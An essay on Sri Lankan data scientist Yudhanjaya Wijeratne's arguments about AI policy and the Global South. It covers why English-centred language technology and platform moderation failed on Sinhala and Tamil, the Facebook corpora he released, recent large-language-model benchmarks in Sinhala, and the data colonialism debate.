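# Yudhanjaya Wijeratne on AI policy and the Global South

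## Who Wijeratne is and where his argument comes from

Yudhanjaya Wijeratne (born 1992) is a Sri Lankan data scientist, journalist and science fiction writer. From 2017 to 2021 he worked on data and policy at LIRNEasia, a think tank in Colombo, and in 2019 he co-founded Watchdog, a fact-checking group. In research papers, policy essays and journalism, he has argued that the people who build digital technology, and most of those who debate how to govern it, take English and Western institutions for granted, which leaves countries such as Sri Lanka with tools that work badly in their own languages and little power to get them fixed.

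Policy writers usually discuss this sort of complaint under the heading of the "Global South", meaning the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) treats the term as roughly equivalent to "developing nations". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) sees the important division as one between producers and consumers, in which the North makes most AI and governments and individuals in the South must deal with its makers from a weak position. The label is loose. *Open Society Announces Fellowships for Public Intellectuals in Global South Cities* lists seven cities for the Open Society Foundations' 2025–26 programme, in which Wijeratne holds a fellowship, and they include Lagos and Colombo but also Taipei, which is not poor. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, divide the group by what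 its members can do with AI, and put the Pacific island states and the Caribbean in a separate type. Sri Lanka has a software industry and trained engineers but no large AI company, so what is true there may not be true in Tuvalu or India.

### From technology journalism to LIRNEasia

Wijeratne came to policy indirectly. By his own account, he began in a Colombo computer shop, then became founding editor of Readme.lk, a technology news site, from 2014 to 2016. He also ran Icaruswept, a blog on Sri Lankan politics and culture, and studied how parties and their supporters used Twitter and Facebook in the 2015 general election. He then joined WSO2, a Colombo company that sells middleware (software that lets other programs exchange data), where he helped design a monitor for the 2016 American election. According to LIRNEasia's profile, *Yudhanjaya Wijeratne*, it analysed close to a million tweets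 a day. Most text about an American election is in English, for which good software already existed, but the same work was harder to do in Sri Lanka.

He worked from April 2017 to October 2021 at LIRNEasia, which studies telecommunications and digital policy in Asia and tries to persuade governments and regulators to act on its findings. It started in 2004 with two full-time staff and an executive director in one small office, according to LIRNEasia's *Our People*.

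LIRNEasia wants people's phone records because the governments it advises know rather little about their own populations. A census is slow and expensive. Phone networks record which tower handled each call, so anyone who holds the records can count the phones in a district on a given day. In a post for LIRNEasia, Keshan de Silva and Wijeratne described a set of such records covering all of Sri Lanka, mostly from 2013, with codes in place of the subscribers' identities. They had used it to estimate how much the population around Jaffna, in the north, grows during the yearly Nallur festival. The method counts people with two SIM cards twice and misses people without phones, and de Silva and Wijeratne noted that the country had more subscriptions than people. Still, for many questions about transport or disaster relief, a rough current count is more useful than an exact one that is years old.

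Facebook, an American company, held the other major record of Sri Lankan life. One LIRNEasia study built on the Social Connectedness Index, which Michael Bailey of Facebook and others had devised to measure how closely Facebook friendships tie one place to another. Wijeratne's projects at LIRNEasia also included corpora (large bodies of text collected for analysis or for training a model) in Sinhala and Bengali. Since then, he has focused much of his public advocacy on pressing Facebook and its rivals to share data with local researchers.

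### Three languages, two blocks

About three quarters of Sri Lankans are Sinhalese, and their language, Sinhala, has its own script and few speakers outside the island. Tamils and most Muslims speak Tamil, which has far more speakers in southern India. English is a common language between the communities and is used in much of business and higher education. Language has been a political issue since 1956, when parliament made Sinhala the sole official language. Tamil gained official status only in the late 1980s. By then the state was at war with the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, who fought for a separate Tamil state from 1983 until the army defeated them in 2009. After the war, Muslims became the main target of communal violence, with serious riots at Aluthgama in 2014 and around Kandy in 2018.

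Sri Lankans had meanwhile moved much of their public conversation to Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and Viber, all run from abroad. When anti-Muslim posts spread in Sinhala, the companies were poorly equipped to read them. *Identifying racist social media comments in Sinhala language*, a paper on automatically detecting such posts, mentions a statement in which the platforms blamed their failure to moderate on a lack of translators. Wimalasena (2022), in a University of Colombo thesis, writes that the Sri Lankan authorities also lacked capable Sinhala interpreters.

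The government has blocked social media platforms during several crises, and the blocks in 2018 and 2019 are the most relevant to Wijeratne's argument. On 7 March 2018, while mobs were attacking Muslim homes and shops in Digana and other places near Kandy, it blocked Facebook and several messaging services for about a week. According to a post on LIRNEasia's *Yudhanjaya Wijeratne* page, the official reason was hate speech on Facebook, which the government linked to the violence. On 21 April 2019, Easter Sunday, suicide bombers attacked churches and hotels and killed more than 260 people. The government blocked the main platforms the same day to stop false news reports from spreading, and restored them on 30 April.

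Watchdog began during the second block. Wijeratne writes in *Watchdog Sri Lanka* that he and four others founded it two days after the bombings and had a fact-checking app running within 36 hours. According to WordDisk's *Watchdog (research collective)*, one rumour they debunked was that Muslims had poisoned the water supply in a district near Colombo. Within three months, by Wijeratne's figures, the group had 25 to 30 active volunteers and more than 200,000 users. It relaunched in January 2022, as the economy collapsed, with $340,000 from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project and a paid staff working in Sinhala, Tamil and English. The team plotted more than 600 protests on a map that Reuters used, and wrote software that directed donated medicines to public hospitals. This work gave Wijeratne first-hand experience of checking claims in languages that the platforms could hardly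 process.

### A critic who uses the tools

None of this made him oppose AI. At LIRNEasia he built @osunpoet, an Instagram account that published poems made with OpenAI's technology, as an experiment in human-machine collaboration. He wrote his novel *The Salvage Crew* (2020) with the help of his own generative programs and GPT-2, an early large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language). Watchdog later offered a search engine for its archive that ran on a large language model. LIRNEasia's *Yudhanjaya Wijeratne Archives* describes another Watchdog tool, Dissect, which uses AI to help people check facts on Sinhala websites.

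On his *Press* page, Wijeratne describes his first novel, *Numbercaste* (2017), as the story of a social credit system built by Silicon Valley rather than a government. The novel reflects his suspicion of companies that hold information on everyone, which reappears in his policy writing two years later.

### The Asia-Pacific essays

That writing includes a series of essays on long-term trends in the Asia-Pacific up to 2030, which the United Nations Development Programme commissioned from LIRNEasia. The introduction, *An exploration of megatrends*, lists Wijeratne, Merl Chandana, Sriganesh Lokanathan and Shazna Zuhyle as authors, with contributions from Rohan Samarajiva. The essays are undated, but the events they mention place them in 2019.

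The authors object that most forecasting takes the viewpoint of a rich country and misses a region of four billion people. They therefore read national policy documents from the region's influential governments alongside published forecasts, added statistical projections, and put the result to a group of outside experts. Six core essays cover population and resources, the economy, cities, automation, conflict and climate, and thirteen shorter ones cover particular cases such as the Mekong delta or fake news. The authors acknowledge that they concentrate on India and China when discussing internal migration and say almost nothing about indigenous movements. Readers in a small country might fairly object that authors from their own region have overlooked it too.

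LIRNEasia's *The 4th Industrial Proletariat* is the essay most relevant to AI. Its subject is the "4th industrial revolution", the supposed successor to steam, electricity and computing, in which machine learning and robots take over work that people now do. It argues that this threatens Asia because of how the region grew rich. Countries such as Bangladesh, Vietnam and Thailand sell goods made by cheap labour, and the Philippines sells cheap office work. As wages rise and robots get cheaper, foreign buyers will at some point no longer need these workers. These countries then lose jobs and tax revenue just when the state has to pay for retraining. The essay says AI could replace half of the Philippine outsourcing workforce.

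They then argue that data resembles capital more than oil, to which it is often compared. Oil is finite and most people never trade it, whereas data renews itself and nearly everyone exchanges it all the time. Like capital, data brings political and social power as well as money to whoever accumulates enough of it. Both states and companies can do this. India's Aadhaar identity system, which held the fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of some 1.23 billion people, could make welfare far more efficient but could equally serve a surveillance state. Among companies, they describe Facebook, Amazon and Google as working "more like empires than factories".

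The paper is less definite about what a government in the region should do about it. It notes that China and Vietnam require domestic data to stay in the country, and welcomes this for privacy but warns that it may stifle local innovation. It is more critical of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts the use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. Since most machine learning depends on such reuse, the paper concludes that Asian copies of the law would hold back local AI. That conclusion is too hasty, because the GDPR allows reuse for compatible purposes and makes allowances for research. The paper's more promising suggestion is that small countries bargain with the platforms through regional blocs such as ASEAN, as small European states do through the EU.

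The essay ends hopeful about people working alongside machines, and this part has aged worst. Its model is "centaur" chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. In the studies the authors cite, these teams beat humans or programs playing alone, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. The authors also reasoned that people would keep their value because they are generalists while AI is narrow, an argument that general-purpose language models have greatly weakened.

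### The argument in three claims

Three claims run through this body of work, though they appear in different texts and with different co-authors.

Wijeratne has done more research of his own on the claim that technology made for English fails elsewhere than on any of his other claims. This research appears in papers on language technology from 2019 and in a collection of Sinhala text from Facebook that he published with Nisansa de Silva in 2020. The trends essays hardly discuss the claim.

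A few foreign companies hold the data and the computing power. The main source for the point about data is *The 4th Industrial Proletariat*, which has four authors, so the credit is shared. The essay gives much less support for the point about computing power, and one passage even weakens it by listing cheap processing and free, open-source code among the things that spread automation. The essay does stress money, observing that private investment in American AI firms dwarfs what Asian governments spend. LIRNEasia's *The Next Big Economy*, a companion essay, adds a McKinsey analysis of nearly 6,000 large companies in which the top tenth took 80 percent of economic profit. The same analysis found that firms from China, India, Japan and South Korea had raised their share of the leading group from 7 to 22 percent. From Sri Lanka's position, then, "foreign" has to include Chinese companies as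 well as American ones.

Wijeratne argues, mostly in commentary on events, that local governments respond with poor tools. He examined 63,800 Facebook posts and 30,000 tweets to see whether the block of 2018 had worked, and four days after the Easter bombings he published an article in Slate against the new block. In a LIRNEasia post he also attacked a draft cyber-security bill that would have let a new agency designate even private companies' computers as critical infrastructure and enter their premises to inspect them. The prediction in *The Next Big Economy* that governments lack the understanding, skill and political will to regulate new technologies comes from David Galipeau, one of the experts consulted for it, rather than from Wijeratne.

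In 2019, some of this work concerned the governance of AI as such, but in a narrower sense than the phrase now has. The "AI" of the trends essays is mostly machine learning for a single task, discussed as a matter of jobs, surveillance and bargaining power. The language papers deal with text analysis, and the writing on the blocks deals with social media. Applying the argument to today's chatbots is reasonable but requires new evidence.

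Wijeratne's most direct role in AI policy began in February 2025, when the government's Information and Communication Technology Agency (ICTA) named him one of thirteen members of a committee to advise on Sri Lanka's AI strategy, from regulation to research and public services (ICTA, 2025). By June, the government had decided to dissolve the committee and hand its work to permanent agencies, as ICTA's *National AI Policy Development & Implementation to be Institutionalised within GovTech* (2025) announced. By his own account, Wijeratne worked on two practical projects: making it easier for citizens to deal with the state through a government information centre, and creating datasets for Sinhala and Tamil. Both stayed on ICTA's list after the committee was dissolved.

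## Why language technology made for English fails in Sri Lanka

Natural language processing is the use of computers to analyse, translate or generate human language. Search engines depend on it, and so do systems that look for hate speech among millions of posts. In 2019 Wijeratne, de Silva and Shanmugarasa asked, in *Natural Language Processing for Government*, a white paper for LIRNEasia, what a government could do with it if its citizens wrote in a language other than English. Researchers in New York State had already sorted petitions to the Obama White House by topic, and a Japanese team had used tweets to warn people of earthquakes faster than the national weather agency did. But the great majority of such systems ran on English text, and most would fail even on ungrammatical English.

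Wijeratne turned a draft of the white paper into an essay for the American magazine Foreign Policy and moved the argument from government offices to social media. LIRNEasia's *Big Tech Is as Monolingual as Americans* (2019) reprints the opening, where he grants that Facebook and Twitter have fairly comprehensive rules about what they want removed. He calls language "the biggest barrier to policing social media", meaning that the companies cannot find what they want to delete.

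### From raw text to hate speech

Suppose a program has to decide whether a Sinhala post calls for an attack on a mosque. The textbook method was to build such a program in layers, and Wijeratne and colleagues took their layers from a 2001 account by Elizabeth Liddy. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so a gap near the bottom spoils the results of every layer above it.

Language technology depends on a corpus, a body of text from which a program learns which words exist and which ones occur together. Sinhala had one of decent size, about 119 million words, drawn largely from formal writing such as newspapers, textbooks and government gazettes. Wijeratne and de Silva (2020), in *Sinhala Language Corpora and Stopwords from a Decade of Sri Lankan Facebook*, note that the links to it had gone dead, though a copy survived in the archive of one of the two. Tamil was better off, with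 some 150 million words assembled by one academy alone, though part of that is ancient and medieval literature, which is of little use for analysing Facebook posts.

Burmese had an even more basic problem, in the codes computers use to store letters. Most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font that assigns those codes differently from Unicode, the international standard. A program that expects Unicode reads a Zawgyi post as garbled text, and one trained on a mix of the two learns two spellings for the same word. Myanmar began its official move to Unicode only in October 2019.

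The program must then split the text into words. English, Sinhala and Tamil put spaces between words, but Burmese mostly does not, so Burmese software has to infer where each word ends. But when Wijeratne and de Silva used R, a standard programming language for statistics, to delete punctuation from Sinhala text, it also deleted the sign that silences the vowel built into a consonant. They switched to another language, Perl, and removed unwanted characters one at a time.

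The next step is to reduce words to their roots, so that "burn", "burned" and "burning" count as one word. Sinhala words change their endings far more than English words do, so without a tool to strip the endings, a list of hateful words catches only the exact forms entered in it. Wijeratne and colleagues found four attempts at such a tool for Sinhala, two of them for verbs only, but none was available to outsiders. Tamil had many such tools, dating back to 2001, including two for the Sri Lankan variety.

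A program needs grammar to identify who is to attack whom. Outsiders could read papers about Sinhala taggers (which mark each word as a noun, verb and so on) and parsers (which work out the structure of a sentence), but could not get the tools themselves. Two fairly advanced Tamil parsers scored below 75 percent. Even if one were available, a parser trained on Sinhala newspapers would struggle on Facebook. De Silva (2019), in *Survey on Publicly Available Sinhala Natural Language Processing Tools and Research*, explains that in written Sinhala the verb must agree with its subject in gender, number and person, whereas speakers can use one form for all subjects and order words more freely.

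After that, the program has to deal with meaning, such as knowing that a word names a religious group or that two words are near-synonyms. Researchers had begun a Sinhala WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, but it seems to have vanished along with its website, and a second attempt stalled. Even stopwords, the common words such as "the" that programs discard before analysis, were a problem. Wijeratne and de Silva derived a list by counting words in Facebook posts, and because so many of the posts were political, the list included "president" and "Rajapaksa". Discarding those words would remove information about whom a post discussed. Aung, Montalan and colleagues (2026) find in *BURMESE-SAN* that Burmese is still short of good data, tools and tests, though it has more than 43 million speakers.

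Wijeratne's examples of how far languages differ are uneven. He likes to point out that English has three tenses and Sinhala only two, past and non-past. But many grammarians also count two tenses in English, because its verbs have a past form but no future form, only a helper such as "will", and English is not considered hard for computers. Another of his examples is topic extraction, in which a program groups words that tend to occur together to guess what documents are about. Researchers ran it on proceedings of the European Parliament in 11 languages and got different results in each. The white paper calls the differences "subtle", but Wijeratne left that word out when he reused the example in a later post for a London School of Economics blog. The omission matters because subtle differences across Danish, Greek and Finnish suggest that the method works fairly well in different languages.

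Wijeratne gives better evidence in the same post, where he describes trying models from Facebook's research lab on colloquial Sinhala. One of them classified code-mixed Sinhala as Punjabi. Code-mixing means using two or more languages in one sentence or message, often in one script, and it is common on Sri Lankan social media. The model was probably fastText, a free Facebook tool that he and de Silva had used to sort posts by language. It was trained on text from Wikipedia and two other collections, and it labelled a Sinhala political statement typed in English letters as a mixture of English and Indonesian. Such mistakes matter because a platform has to know what language a post is in before it can choose a program or a moderator to read it. But fastText was a compressed public tool, so its mistakes don't show how well Facebook's own moderation system worked. Wijeratne and de Silva used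 the wrong labels to find code-mixed posts, which was much easier than looking for them by hand.

### The capitalism of languages

Specialists call a language like Sinhala resource-poor, meaning that it has little of the digital text and software that language technology needs. Wijeratne and colleagues also put Tamil in this class, even though it has around 74 million speakers. They head their discussion "The capitalism of languages" because the lack of resources perpetuates itself. Researchers prefer a language in which somebody has already done the groundwork, since they get interesting results sooner. Those results attract money and more researchers, who produce more data and better tools, and the next student has even more reason to pick English. De Silva observes that Sinhala has neither the economic pull of English nor as many speakers as Chinese.

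Companies can ignore unprofitable languages, but governments have to deal with citizens in whatever languages they speak, and India's constitution alone lists 22. Governments that work in resource-poor languages must therefore do without the tools or wait for a foreign company to supply them, and then depend on that company. Wijeratne and colleagues would prefer that governments work with universities to build the basic resources themselves. These include public corpora in every national language, which must be updated as usage changes and may need separate formal and informal parts. They also want machine-readable dictionaries and, with help from linguists, tools that split text into words, tag the words, find their roots and parse sentences.

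Their appendix on Sinhala suggests that foreign neglect was only part of the problem. One group after another in Sri Lanka had built much the same tool from scratch, without citing the others, and then kept it to themselves or lost it. In the September 2026 revision of his survey, De Silva was still complaining about unpublished data and code.

The appendix also includes a more hopeful result, from an experiment de Silva ran in 2015. He first sorted Sinhala news articles by subject by translating them crudely into English, word by word, and applying advanced English tools. He then compared this with using simple tools on the original Sinhala. The simple Sinhala method was more accurate, because a single inflected Sinhala word can express what takes several words in English. So the groundwork for a new language does not always have to include every tool developed for English.

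### Will or ability

Critics of the platforms argue that the companies could have done the work but chose to spend the money elsewhere. Their best evidence is the Facebook Papers, internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, took from the company and that a group of news organisations reported on in October 2021. Sheera Frenkel and Davey Alba wrote in the New York Times that 87 percent of Facebook's budget for time spent on classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North America had about a tenth of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figure left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom work in other countries. Elizabeth Culliford and Brad Heath of Reuters reported that in 2020 the company had no program for detecting misinformation in Burmese, and none for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of the main languages of Ethiopia.

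Budgets alone cannot settle the dispute, because a language that was too hard would also end up without tools. Myanmar provides better evidence, because Facebook's effort there changed sharply while the language stayed the same. Facebook reported that in the last quarter of 2017 it found 13 percent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, after United Nations investigators had condemned its role in the violence against the Rohingya, the share was 63 percent. These figures leave out any hate speech that Facebook missed, but such a large improvement within a year shows that Burmese was not too hard for the company to moderate.

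The platforms' own excuse in Sri Lanka was that they lacked translators, who can read Sinhala without a corpus or a parser.

Wijeratne points to Facebook's scale. The company would have to hire half its users to review the other half, he writes, so machines must handle the routine cases and people the exceptions. That is fair for a whole platform in ordinary times, but it is a weaker excuse for a week of riots in one small country, when a few dozen more Sinhala readers reviewing posts that users had already reported might have made a real difference. The two explanations, that the companies lacked the ability and that they lacked the will, also overlap, because a language stays resource-poor until someone with money pays for the resources. Still, a fine or a new law might have produced a working Sinhala filter in 2018 if the companies lacked the will, but not if they lacked the ability.

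### What large language models changed

Wijeratne and colleagues expected methods built for English to work reasonably well in closely related languages, but to range from "horribly inaccurate" to impossible in distant ones. Most of the work would therefore have to start again for each language. Large language models have made much of this claim outdated. Developers train one model on text in many languages at once, and much of what it learns from English carries over to the others, even without a Sinhala parser. Some of the other limits described in the white paper are also gone. For example, it cites a line by the novelist Terry Pratchett, with allusions to Lucifer and Darwin, as beyond any existing program, but current chatbots can explain both allusions.

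*SinhalaMMLU* (Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 7,044 Sinhala multiple-choice questions from Sri Lankan school exams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 67.65 percent right and GPT-4o 62.95 percent, while many smaller open models stayed around 22 percent, about the score expected from guessing. On 1,608 questions about Sinhala literature and Sri Lankan culture, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both dropped to about 39 percent. Some of that drop must come from a lack of knowledge rather than poor Sinhala, since a model can understand a question about traditional dance and still not know the answer. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have overtaken them.

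Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, tested more recent models on 1,000 items in both Sinhala and English. Each item has a question and two statements, and the model must say whether one, both or neither can be justified by values that most respondents to a Sri Lankan survey endorsed.

| Model | English (% correct) | Sinhala (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.1 | 95.5 |
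| Kimi K2 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 92.1 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.4 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 63.9 |
| Command R | 71.1 | 28.6 |

The best models now do as well in written Sinhala as in English on this test. The survey had only 205 respondents, all volunteers, and people everywhere hold many of the values in it, so the scores reflect how well a model reads Sinhala more than how well it knows Sri Lanka.

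The differences between developers also bear on the dispute about will, because by early 2025 a model's competence in written Sinhala depended largely on what its developer chose to train for. Google released Gemma 3 about three months after Meta released Llama 3.3. Gemma was well under half the size of Llama, but it scored 23 points higher in Sinhala and almost the same in English. Meta, which owns Facebook, does not necessarily use Llama to moderate the platform.

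Detecting offensive posts is closer to Wijeratne's subject than answering exam questions is. In *Subasa*, Haturusinghe, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 tweets in Sinhala script that Sri Lankan annotators had marked as offensive or not, and kept 2,500 for the test. They scored models by macro F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were offensive with the share of offensive posts that the model flagged, and macro F1 averages the results for offensive and inoffensive posts. GPT-4o, with no training on the tweets, scored 0.733. XLM-R, a far smaller model, scored 0.82 after training on the remaining tweets and 0.84 with an extra training step.

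Facebook published XLM-R, a model whose training text included Sinhala, in late 2019, some months after the Foreign Policy essay. From then on, anyone with several thousand labelled tweets could have built a usable detector without most of the layers in the white paper, although even the best version was wrong about one tweet in six. The main local work left was labelling the tweets, which still required people who read Sinhala. The circle that Wijeratne described had not ended. In 2025, Perspective, a Google tool that many sites and researchers use to score comments for abuse, still did not support Sinhala.

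### Sinhala as people type it

These tests all use Sinhala in its own script. Online, many Sri Lankans type it in English letters with no fixed spelling, so that the word for "how" may come out as "kohomada", "kohomd" or "kohomde". Rajapakse and Weerasinghe (2026), in *Script Sensitivity*, ran 24 open models on 500 sentences in both scripts and on 500 more that mixed them. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds each next piece of text easy to predict. For a text of N pieces it is

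$$PPL=\sqrt[N]{\frac{1}{p_1}\cdot\frac{1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{1}{p_N}}$$

where each p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The median model's perplexity was 312 times higher on romanised Sinhala than on Sinhala script, and twice as high on mixed text.

The 312 figure is probably greatly exaggerated. Computers store each Sinhala letter as three bytes. The first is always the same, and the second has only two possible values. A model with no Sinhala vocabulary reads the script byte by byte, so it can easily predict much of each letter, which makes its perplexity look excellent. This would explain why Pythia-410M, a tiny model trained mostly on English, scored best on Sinhala script. Rajapakse and Weerasinghe also left out the large commercial models and did not test any practical task.

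Studies of practical tasks found a smaller problem. *Enhancing Multilingual Sentiment Analysis with Explainability for Sinhala, English, and Code-Mixed Content* (2025) tested models on bank customers' reviews in Sinhala script, romanised Sinhala and mixtures of Sinhala and English. GPT-4o identified the sentiment correctly 81.5 percent of the time without special training, while XLM-R with a list of banking terms reached 88.4 percent. Bank reviews are easy to classify, though, because angry customers have no reason to disguise their complaints. Converting code-mixed romanised text into proper Sinhala is harder. *Swa-bhasha Resource Hub* (2025) scored this task by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human version on a scale of 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.43 when given a few examples, and a model that the Sri Lankan team had tuned for the task scored higher. In both studies,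 a general model worked reasonably well without local help, but a local model did better. Wijeratne's warning that colloquial Sinhala is "a completely different beast" is therefore better supported than his claim about starting again.

Tamil speakers have the same habit, and it confuses software because a program cannot tell romanised Tamil from English by script (*EnTaCs*, 2026). Yet Sri Lankan Tamil has had much less testing. Muthugala and colleagues surveyed Tamil speakers but made no Tamil test items. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) covers the Tamil used in Singapore, with 22 kinds of short test case that include threats, slurs and posts quoting hate to oppose it. Across its Southeast Asian languages, models did worst on slang. The white paper had already warned about dialect, since most tools for recognising names in Tamil came from work on Indian varieties.

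Aung and colleagues tested models on seven Burmese tasks. For hate-speech detection, they included 400 posts and kept the English words and the misspellings people use to evade filters. Across the seven tasks, newer models did substantially better than older ones, as did models with extra training on Southeast Asian languages, while size alone mattered less.

Nobody has yet run the test that would settle the remaining questions. It would use recent public posts by Sri Lankans in Sinhala script, in romanised and mixed Sinhala, and in Sri Lankan Tamil, with labels from Sinhalese, Tamil and Muslim readers and careful English translations for comparison. Current models would classify the posts and their translations with no local examples, then with a hundred, then with several thousand. If the models matched their English scores without local examples, the idea that each language needs its own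 groundwork would lose most of its support. If they needed thousands of labelled posts, and new ones each year as the slang changed, Wijeratne would have been right that the work is local and recurring, though wrong about what it consists of. The platforms could best run this test because they have the posts and the record of what they took down.

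## Who should hold the data and build the tools

In his 2019 Foreign Policy essay, Wijeratne urged Facebook and Google to fix the language gap by improving machine translation and working with local universities on parallel corpora, which are the same texts in two or more languages, aligned so that a machine can learn to translate. If translation into English were good enough, moderators could use everything that already existed for English. Sri Lanka has some of the texts needed because, as de Silva points out, its government publications, laws and news media appear in more than one language. The drawback is that a machine trained on laws learns legal Sinhala.

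Wijeratne was warier when he returned to translation in his post for the London School of Economics blog. With enough text and computing power, he wrote, the companies might get to "good enough", but relying on them would put societies like his "even more in the hands of a small number of corporations". He preferred to publish language data openly, so that local linguists and programmers could build tools from it. The undated post cites text collections that LIRNEasia released in July 2020 and introduces him as a researcher there, so he must have written it between then and October 2021, when he left.

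The dates don't quite support reading this as a loss of faith in the companies. LIRNEasia had asked Facebook for the data in late 2018, before the Foreign Policy essay came out, and the 2019 white paper already called for public corpora. The LSE post also still expresses hope for a "mutually beneficial relationship" with technology firms. The two remedies differ mainly in who keeps the results. Google would own the improved translator and Sri Lankans would use it on Google's terms, whereas anyone could copy an open corpus.

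### A decade of Facebook pages

Wijeratne describes in LIRNEasia's *Bird By Bird* (2020) how the collections came about. His team scraped some data from Facebook, copying it automatically without permission, but he writes that they were ethically obliged to refrain from such tactics. He likens them to those of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns. LIRNEasia instead applied for access to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public pages, and waited about a year. He credits one Facebook employee, Sarah Oh, with pushing the request through.

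Wijeratne and de Silva started from Facebook's list of prominent Sri Lankan pages, which covered politicians, news outlets, celebrities and sports channels, and shortened it to favour Sinhala. They downloaded 1.82 million posts from January 2010 to early February 2020. After they dropped posts without useful text, 1.5 million remained from 533 pages, containing about 28.8 million words of Sinhala, Tamil and English. They left this larger corpus almost raw so others could study how people spell and mix languages.

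For the smaller corpus, they kept the posts that fastText had labelled as Sinhala, then removed links, punctuation and every Latin, Tamil or Chinese character. That left 364,402 posts and 5.4 million words. Cleaning made the corpus easier to use but removed much of what makes Facebook Sinhala hard for software to process. Before cleaning, about 27 percent of the posts labelled Sinhala contained Latin letters, from English words or links. fastText was unlikely to label Sinhala typed entirely in English letters as Sinhala.

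Wijeratne and de Silva present both corpora as colloquial Sinhala, which overstates how colloquial they are. Five pages, including a news channel and three radio stations, supplied a quarter of the posts in the larger one. Radio stations' posts are less formal than a government gazette, but they don't read like the angry comments below them, and the corpora contain no comments. Wijeratne and de Silva also couldn't tell how complete their data was. CrowdTangle returned only around 200,000 posts per request, and they didn't know how it chose them, so they had to assume that the sample was fair.

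LIRNEasia released everything under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use the data, even commercially, provided they give credit and add no terms that restrict others. In the 2026 revision of his survey, de Silva reports that nobody maintains the original repository any more but that a third party has preserved the whole collection. The data survived because the licence allowed this copying, whereas other Sinhala resources disappeared with their websites.

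Much larger collections have since appeared. De Silva lists OSCAR, a multilingual corpus taken from the web, with about 173 million words of Sinhala, and CulturaX, with some 880 million Sinhala tokens (words or pieces of words). Sinhala makes up only 0.01 percent of CulturaX, compared with 0.07 percent for Tamil and 45 percent for English. The Facebook corpora remain useful for the narrower purpose of studying how Sri Lankan politicians and broadcasters wrote over ten years, because each post includes its date and the name of its page.

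Nobody can update Wijeratne's open data in the same way now that Meta has retired CrowdTangle, which it did on 14 August 2024. UN Sri Lanka's *UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech in Sri Lanka* (2024) reports that this hurt the monitoring of Facebook in the country. The data had depended on a favour that Meta could withdraw.

### Data colonialism

Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego give a harsher account of what such companies do, which they call data colonialism. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they argue that taking data from human life for profit continues the appropriation of land and labour under colonial rule. They place this thesis within a wider body of work tracing continuities between colonialism and capitalism in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021).

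In an interview early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Mejias told Anri van der Spuy, a doctoral researcher at the LSE, that data colonialism, unlike historical colonialism, involves no brutal physical violence or racialised slavery. But he thinks both serve to dispossess people. His example is the Requerimiento, a document that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to Native Americans before taking their property. He argues that platforms' terms of use likewise redefine what people have in language those people cannot follow. He rejects paying each user for their data because the taking would continue.

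"Dispossess" is the weak point of the comparison. A person whose post is copied still has the post, unlike a farmer whose land is seized. Mejias partly answers this by arguing that people lose something less tangible, as companies track their time and private life and sell access to both. That is a real harm, though it is closer to surveillance than to theft.

Wijeratne shares the worry about concentrated power. The LIRNEasia essay he co-wrote in 2019 compared Facebook, Amazon and Google to empires. But he does not use the term "data colonialism" in the Foreign Policy essay, the LSE post or *Bird By Bird*, and does not seem to have adopted it elsewhere. Other writers have applied it to Sri Lanka, including Ranasinghe Arachchige (2025) in *Mannar Voices*, an article about an island in the north-west.

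He also disagrees with the thesis about what the problem is. Wijeratne complains that Sri Lankan researchers can hardly get at Facebook's huge store of Sri Lankan text, so he wants more people to have copies. Couldry and Mejias think the collecting itself is wrong and that a public copy does not undo it. Wijeratne's position is nearer to that of Okolo and Raji (2026), who use "technological colonialism" in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* to mean that poorer countries have to adopt AI systems designed for other places, which is a complaint about dependence on foreign products.

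The remedies differ too. Mejias had suggested in an article for Al Jazeera that countries in the South declare data a national resource, nationalise it and charge Facebook and Google for using it. He told van der Spuy that this began as a thought exercise and that a tax would be enough. A tax could pay for the corpora Wijeratne wants. Nationalisation would suit him much less, because it would give the record of what Sri Lankans say to a state whose 2018 block of Facebook he calls collective punishment.

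Couldry and Mejias's argument could be made against Wijeratne's own corpora, because Facebook permitted the release of the posts but the people who wrote them never agreed to it. I think the harm is small in this case, since politicians and radio stations post to reach the public.

The objection would be far stronger against a corpus of comments by ordinary users, the data most needed to build a hate-speech detector. The licence is more doubtful, since it allows commercial use of text that belongs to the broadcasters and politicians who wrote it.

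Foreign companies can also use an open corpus, and those with the most computing power may profit most. Wijeratne accepted this when he allowed commercial use. Facebook gained little because it already had the posts. Any other company that trains on them may improve how its product handles Sinhala. The licence stops a company from preventing others from using the data, but it doesn't stop the company from charging for a model trained on it.

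### Dissect

LIRNEasia's *Introducing Dissect* (2023) announced a web application that Wijeratne and the engineer Ishan Marikar had developed at Watchdog with a grant from The Asia Foundation. A user pastes in a link, and Dissect picks out the text's claims, assumptions and sources, and the people or organisations it mentions. The fact-checker then decides what is true. This is sensible, because a program that made that decision would need a constant supply of new facts.

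The announcement is unclear about which languages Dissect can read. It advertises compatibility with Sinhala websites but describes the app as reading English text, with Tamil and Bengali still to come. If Dissect translates Sinhala pages into English first, it relies on the kind of machine translation Wijeratne asked the companies for in 2019.

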